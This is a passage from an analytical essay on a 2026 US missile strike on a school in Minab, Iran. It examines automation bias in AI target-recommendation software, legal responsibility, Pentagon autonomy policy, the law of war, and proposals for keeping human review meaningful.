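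*When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis, suggests that AI may have "laundered" the old error by making it look like a confident analytical finding. An officer who sees a recommendation may assume the software weighed several sources, when it may have had only one entry from before 2016. The legal blog Völkerrechtsblog likewise warns against treating human error as separate from the systems that shape how people handle intelligence.

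But automation bias cannot be the whole explanation, because commanders dismissed correct software alerts about old intelligence. If both CNN and Bloomberg are right, people at Central Command trusted software that gave them targets but overrode software that would have delayed them. Pressure to deliver a long list of targets quickly would produce that pattern.

### Who is responsible

That a human made the final decision does not settle who was at fault. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. Orenstein divides that duty among Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the commander who approves the strike. Some of them could have done their part properly and still missed the error. For example, a lawyer who read a file describing a naval building would have found nothing unlawful in it.

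In March, Orenstein thought a war crimes prosecution was unlikely to succeed without evidence of intent or of a specific warning to commanders. Dereliction of duty under American military law seemed a more realistic charge, because it requires only that someone neglected a duty they knew or should have known they had. CNN's report in July strengthened the case for dereliction. The alerts seem to have concerned the age of the intelligence, not the presence of a school, so they are better evidence of negligence than of intent. The United Nations mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

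Woodcock and Dorsey expect AI to make responsibility harder to trace, because it becomes less clear what information each person had or ignored. Responsibility for the Minab strike might, in one respect, be easier to trace than they fear. If the targeting software logged who dismissed each alert, investigators would have a more precise record than they would have of a conversation between two officers. They might also be able to tell from Maven's logs whether anyone opened the underlying images before accepting its recommendation.

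### Would a slower process have caught it?

The closest precedent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in 1999, during the Kosovo war, which was a mistake that people made by hand. *Kill Chain* (2026), Artificial Bureaucracy's essay on the history of targeting, describes how it happened. The CIA wanted to bomb a Yugoslav arms agency and had its street address but no coordinates, so analysts estimated the location from three outdated maps. American aircraft bombed the embassy, 440 meters from the intended building, and killed three people. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's database did not contain the new address. Each reviewer relied on the one before. An intelligence analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts that night, but the strike went ahead.

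The close parallel with the analyst's 2019 note suggests that a manual process using the same database could easily have made the same mistake. Skilled staff were also scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the early Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the jobs. Maven therefore did not cause that loss of skill, although it may have made the loss easier to tolerate.

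*Kill Chain* also cites evidence that slower decisions can help, from a study of urgent air strikes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers led some shifts at the air headquarters and took longer to weigh the risks. Those shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant collateral damage. But the British also worked under stricter rules of engagement, which may have ruled out the riskiest strikes regardless of how long the officers took to decide.

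Extra time would have saved the school only if someone had used it to get information from outside the database. The table shows how this applies to each failure.

| Failure | What could have corrected it | Would a slower process have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note never reached the target database | A connection between the two systems | No |
| Reviews kept the old label | Recent images or a public map | Only if reviewers had looked at them |
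| Commanders bypassed the alerts | Re-vetting the old entries | Yes, since they bypassed the alerts to save time |
| Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site | More specialists, with a say in the process | Only with the staff to do the work |
| Officers trusted Maven's recommendation | A source that Maven had not used | Only if they had consulted one |

Checking the strike list would not have taken long. If comparing a site with current images and a public map takes 20 minutes, checking the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day would take 333 hours, or 28 analysts working one 12-hour shift. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency that supplies satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands. Keeping the whole database current is a much bigger job. The former DIA analyst put the number of potential targets in Iran in the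 hundreds of thousands, and checking 200,000 sites once at the same rate would take one person about 33 years of full-time work. The database was therefore bound to contain old entries, but the military could have rechecked the sites it was about to bomb.

A slower process might also have spared the school by limiting the number of targets. If the staff had been able to prepare only 200 for the first day, a naval building in a provincial town might not have been among them. The school would have been spared by luck rather than judgment, but fewer old errors would still have led to strikes.

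Military reviewers normally check targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers who notice something odd can have software compare old and new satellite images of the site pixel by pixel. This comparison might have detected the new wall, but a site would get one only if someone was already suspicious of it. It is not known whether anyone requested one for Minab.

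The Minab strike fits Larry Lewis's warning to O'Connor that AI can speed up errors that start with an unchallenged assumption, in this case that the building still belonged to the navy. Nobody had successfully challenged that assumption in ten years of slow, mostly manual work, so Maven did not remove a working check. But according to Bloomberg, it cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and those hours had at least given staff a chance to check.

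Lewis's main test is whether anyone checks the results afterwards, and the response to Minab was also poor by that standard. Analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week. The third, in which the DIA normally reviews all imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. An American official told Cohen that the formal investigation was meant to replace it. Cohen's other sources said Central Command let only a few officers see what investigators had learned, although the information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes.

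### More software to check the software

By September, Central Command had changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, lists dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity, and they must review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before anyone authorizes a strike.

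These changes address the actual failure, because a public map or a business listing comes from outside the military's databases and can contradict them, much as the direct satellite data contradicted the false warnings of nuclear attack in 1979. Software can also compare thousands of sites with such sources, which no staff could do by hand in a day. Albergotti's argument that AI could have prevented the strike is persuasive on this point.

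The benefit of the new software depends on what reviewers do with its flags. Suppose a target list contains 100 civilian buildings by mistake, and reviewers would catch 50 of them without the software. The software flags 90 of the 100. If reviewers remove all the flagged buildings and check the rest as carefully as before, they will miss only 5. If they stop checking buildings without a flag, they will miss 10. If they also dismiss half the flags because they are in a hurry, they will miss 55, which is more than they would miss without the software. Commanders dismissed correct alerts before the Minab strike, so the last case is realistic.

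Central Command could find out which case it is in by counting how many flags officers override, who overrides them and how often later evidence proves the flag right. It could also put known schools and clinics into practice target lists, leave some of them without a flag, and see whether reviewers still find them. If reviewers find fewer of the unflagged buildings than they did before the changes, they are relying on the software to look for them. Requiring a named officer to resolve each flag before a strike can proceed would make the warnings harder to ignore, but it would also slow strikes down somewhat.

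Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so even a perfect flag would solve only part of the original problem. An analyst who learns from Maven that a naval building is now a school still has to get the official entry changed, or the next headquarters to use it may receive the old label. The entry for the school in Minab had gone uncorrected for more than six years when the missiles struck. In July, Senator Tim Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target's label and what happens to the target afterwards. The time between an analyst's report and a corrected entry would be a useful measure of improvement.

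## What the rules require of human judgment

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons applies to the missiles that hit the school in Minab, but probably not to the software that reportedly recommended the target. The policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. An updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as those that select and engage targets by themselves once a person has activated them. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), semi-autonomous weapons should engage only targets "that have been selected by an operator". A Tomahawk flies itself to a place an officer has chosen, so it is most naturally classed as semi-autonomous.

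### How much judgment is "appropriate"

Designers must build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human in the loop or set a minimum time or amount of information for that judgment. The Washington research institute CNAS (2023) noted that the 2023 rewrite left the phrase unchanged and that it is central to the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticizes the phrase as ambiguous.

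Vague wording lets the rules cover both the crew of an anti-missile gun, who have seconds to decide, and a commander planning to bomb a building, who may have days. No single minimum would suit both. But the vagueness also makes a breach hard to prove, because an officer who approves a target after 36 seconds can call that appropriate in the circumstances.

The directive is more specific about design and approval. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit its data sources. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before units receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises.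 The second exemption would cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode guarding an air base against missiles. Breaking Defense reported that officials can waive the review for "urgent military need", and that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to undergo it.

Software that only recommends targets falls largely outside these rules because the directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". Suppose Maven ranks a building first, an officer accepts the ranking and a missile hits the building. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target, whether the officer glanced at the ranking or studied the site for a day. An army that automates the choice of target in its planning software therefore faces less review than one that puts the same algorithm in the missile.

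Despite the exclusion, the directive still applies to the officer in this example, because anyone who authorizes the use of a semi-autonomous weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. But it does not require anyone to test whether the software helps the officer exercise that care. If the rule on auditing data sources had covered Maven, its developers would have had to let staff see the data behind each recommendation. That might have exposed the old database entry for the school.

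### The two memoranda of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. His memorandum, which the Department of War (2026) issued under the administration's new name for the Defense Department, starts seven leading projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI for "decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system does what its users intend.

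The memorandum's public text does not remove the requirement for human judgment, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) states that the memorandum apparently did. The text never mentions Directive 3000.09 or human judgment, but there is also a classified annex. The memorandum does create a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so the board may be able to waive parts of it. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a provision on such waivers in the defense act for fiscal year 2026.

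For decision support, the choice of measurements may matter more than the waivers. Officials must report how fast the leading projects deploy AI. Future funding will depend mainly on how much personnel use the AI systems and how much the systems affect missions. The memorandum does not require officials to report how often people correct the software, so a headquarters where officers accept every recommendation could score very well.

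President Trump signed a second memorandum on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the directive's 2023 text remains the best guide to what American policy requires. The memorandum also keeps commanders accountable and defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so software cannot formally hold a place in it. Delegating decisions to software in practice would not break this rule, however, because every individual would still be in place.

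Some members of Congress want the new directive to cover recommendations. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the directive would protect against the risks of using targeting recommendations from AI decision support. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Coons and Reed, concerns the review of autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities", a term broad enough to include Maven. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it is uncertain whether the Senate's draft rules will become law, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

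### Duties under the law of war

The law of war applies whatever tools an army uses. A 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main duties. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its core rules on attacks bind all states as customary law.

*Distinction* means forces may attack only fighters and military objectives, and must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Under *precautions*, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

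None of these duties has a numerical threshold. A person has to decide in each case whether a Lavender score of 80 out of 100 still leaves doubt about a man, or whether an estimated ten civilian deaths would be excessive. A general threshold can inform that decision, but an officer who has no way to learn anything else about the man can hardly resolve the doubt.

Courts judge commanders by what a reasonable, reasonably well-informed person could have concluded from the information available at the time, so an honest mistake is not automatically a crime. A commander who relied on software that had proved accurate in similar cases, and saw nothing to contradict it, might well have acted reasonably. The defense is weaker if the commander could have opened a contradicting image with one click, and weaker still if the software had displayed a warning that its intelligence was old.

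Better software can also make the legal standard more demanding. If a program can compare old and new images of a site in minutes, that check has become feasible, and a commander has less excuse for skipping it. Critics fear that the software's speed will also make brief human reviews seem reasonable. Armies could come to expect more checking by software and, at the same time, less scrutiny from the people who read the results.

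### Whether decision support needs a legal review

The 1977 treaty also requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews new weapons under its own directives. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether a system that recommends targets is a means or method of warfare.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to treat it as one and make the review mandatory. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American research institute CSIS, goes further, arguing that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. The case for this is that such software can change how an army fights more than a new missile does. Israel used familiar types of bombs, but Lavender let the army attack thousands of junior militants it had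 not previously tracked.

The argument against reviewing decision support as a weapon is that a recommendation injures nobody. Maps, satellites and spreadsheets also help officers choose targets, and lawyers do not review them as weapons. Reviewers also assess whether a weapon's normal use would be lawful, but the lawfulness of decision support depends on who uses it, how fast and with what other information. They might approve Maven for a staff that examines every file, and another headquarters might then use it at ten times the pace.

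That objection seems to call for a different kind of review that approves the software together with stated conditions of use. For example, lawyers could approve a system for locating vehicles but not for judging whether a person belongs to an armed group, or they could limit the number of nominations per reviewer. The main practical difficulty would be updates, because the Pentagon could never meet its 30-day target if each new model needed a three-month review. A short test on old cases with known answers could show whether an update had changed the system enough to need another full review.

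### International texts

Governments have made broader promises about human judgment in international texts, but few are binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It covers decision support as well as weapons. States that endorse it agree that people who use or approve military AI should have training to reduce the risk of automation bias, but the declaration does not provide for inspections or penalties.

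A United Nations expert group has been discussing a possible agreement on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) welcomed the structure of the draft in September, which combines prohibitions with regulations and emphasizes the human role in using force. Earlier versions included measures to reduce automation bias among operators. The group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026, but the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would mostly not cover software that recommends a target to a person.

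Many states in these talks prefer the term "meaningful human control". They define it in several ways, but it always implies that the human role must be more than formal. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, 42 states supported the term in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia was not among them. Britain uses both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control" in its policies, so a state's choice of term is a poor guide to how strictly it supervises its systems.

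The conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain cover the widest range of uses. The Netherlands and South Korea organized the first, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a plan of action. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document. The United States and China did not sign.

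| Text | What it asks of people | Covers software that only recommends? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Do everything feasible to verify a target | Yes, through the duties of its users | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment | Mostly not | Within the Pentagon, with waivers |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons | Keep a human role in the use of force | Mostly not | No |
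| Political Declaration | Train users to resist automation bias | Yes | No |
| NATO principles | Apply judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | Yes | No |

States have written their most detailed rules for the weapon itself. The law of war is binding and covers more than weapons, but it leaves commanders to work out how much checking is enough.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

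Anthropic, a private company, also tried to set limits on military AI in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon already used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and reportedly in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked how the military was using the model. Officials worried that the company might try to restrict the military's use of it, and they asked AI suppliers to allow use for "all lawful purposes".

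Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Hegseth ordered the company labeled a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon soon signed an agreement with OpenAI that allowed any lawful use. The president's June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

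The contested limits did not cover decision support. Anthropic objected to weapons that would select and attack targets with no human involvement, but in Maven, Claude reportedly suggested and ranked targets for people to approve. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, officers could have kept using the model this way in Iran. Despite their bitter dispute over autonomous weapons, the company and the government both accepted a use that was already influencing where American forces attacked.

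The military has a strong argument against letting suppliers set limits. A company that can switch off a targeting system during a war has power over the campaign that no voter or commander gave it. But suppliers know things about their models that officers don't. A contract could require suppliers to report faults and test results without giving them a veto over operations.

### What would keep the human check real

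By September, members of Congress were asking whether human approval was enough. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission announced a hearing on subjects including decision support and the erosion of meaningful human control. The commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that cannot write laws, heard five witnesses on 16 September, including Steven Feldstein and a deputy director at Human Rights Watch. Witnesses said that human approval might not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

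In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch had already asked states for a moratorium until, among other things, the speed and scale of military AI were within the "cognitive capacities of users" and life-and-death decisions were not "de facto automated". In their memo from the research institute IAPS, Rosen and Anderson-Samways would let the systems stay in use under stricter rules. The table lists their main proposals and several others that follow from the evidence on how control erodes.

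| Proposal | Cause of drift it addresses | Cost in speed | Likely military objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Too many nominations; pressure to match a rival | Minutes per target, or more staff | Some targets will escape |
| A named, accountable officer | Refusing is riskier than approving | Very little | Officers may take the blame for faults they could not see |
| Logged refusals | Brief reviews become normal unnoticed | Almost none | Logs may become quotas, or evidence in court |
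| An independent source | Software controls what reviewers see | Minutes to days | Some targets have only one source |
| Drills without the system | Staff lose the manual method | None in combat | Training time is scarce |
| Acquisition standards | Contractors choose the defaults | Weeks or months before deployment | Rivals will field newer models first |
| Training on failures | Users trust the software too much | None in combat | Trained people soon change jobs |

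A minimum review time would require fewer people than one might expect. At the average pace of the American strikes on Iran, about 340 targets a day, spending 20 minutes on each would take 113 hours a day, or ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would require a careful human review at every stage of the targeting cycle. If that meant 20 minutes at each of four stages before a strike, it would take 38 reviewers. Rejected nominations would add to the work, but a large command could staff it. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would be much harder to staff, because a single 20-minute review of each would keep 333 people busy at the same time.

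Staff defending troops under fire could not always wait 20 minutes, so the rule would need an exception for urgent cases. That exception could become routine, as happened with Patriot when the Army made a mode intended for missile attacks the default. Commanders could limit its use by recording why each case was urgent. A fixed minimum also would not stop an officer from opening a file and looking away, but it would at least make visible the cuts in time and staff that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, at Georgetown University's research center CSET, expect.

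Naming an accountable officer for each engagement would change officers' incentives. If the officer then faced the same penalty for a wrong approval as for a wrong refusal, the threshold for refusing in the earlier example would fall from 80 to 50 percent. The Pentagon already holds that the operator and the chain of command are responsible, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so naming one officer would make an existing principle more precise. But it would be unfair unless officers also had better information. The officer who approved the Minab strike may have had nothing in the file showing that the building was a school.

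Logging adds little work because the software can do most of it automatically. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want to keep the model's reasoning trace, the text in which it works towards a recommendation. They want the trace to be faithful, since a plausible explanation may not match how the model reached its answer. A log of refusals is more useful if someone later checks a sample of both approved and rejected targets against new evidence. Commanders who saw only the refusal rate might simply tell their staff to raise or lower it.

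Independent confirmation would have helped most at Minab, where a public map could have contradicted the military's database. Israel had a version of this rule before the war in Gaza and relaxed it when it wanted more targets. The military objection is strongest when the target is a person or vehicle about to move, because a second source may arrive too late, but it is weak for buildings. A force could require the second source only for fixed targets and still protect most schools and clinics.

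Armed forces have their own reason to practice without the software, because an enemy may jam or hack it. But the January memorandum discourages this by requiring a funding review for exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI". A headquarters could avoid that review and still practice without the software by switching it off halfway through an exercise and comparing the staff's work before and after.

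Acquisition standards would address the choices developers make before deployment, which Blanchard and Bruun pointed out in their work for the Swedish institute SIPRI. A contract could require developers to list every default cut-off and its measured error rate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also have suppliers declare which parts of the system's workings people cannot interpret. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants policymakers to act on autonomous targeting, accepts that the military case for AI is serious because no human team can process information as quickly or on the same scale. Testing before deployment preserves most of that advantage, since the delay comes before the fighting.

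Training is the least disputed proposal. The June memorandum orders a curriculum on what AI systems can do and where they fail. Experiments suggest that officers should practice on software that makes mistakes, although direct tests are lacking. Patriot units lost much of the benefit of training when trained soldiers left too soon.

People inside the Pentagon would need to supervise all of this. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, who surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. These ten are a small sample of more than 300 projects,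 and some were at an early stage. The office that helps staff apply the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had hired only three by February 2026, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the remaining posts.
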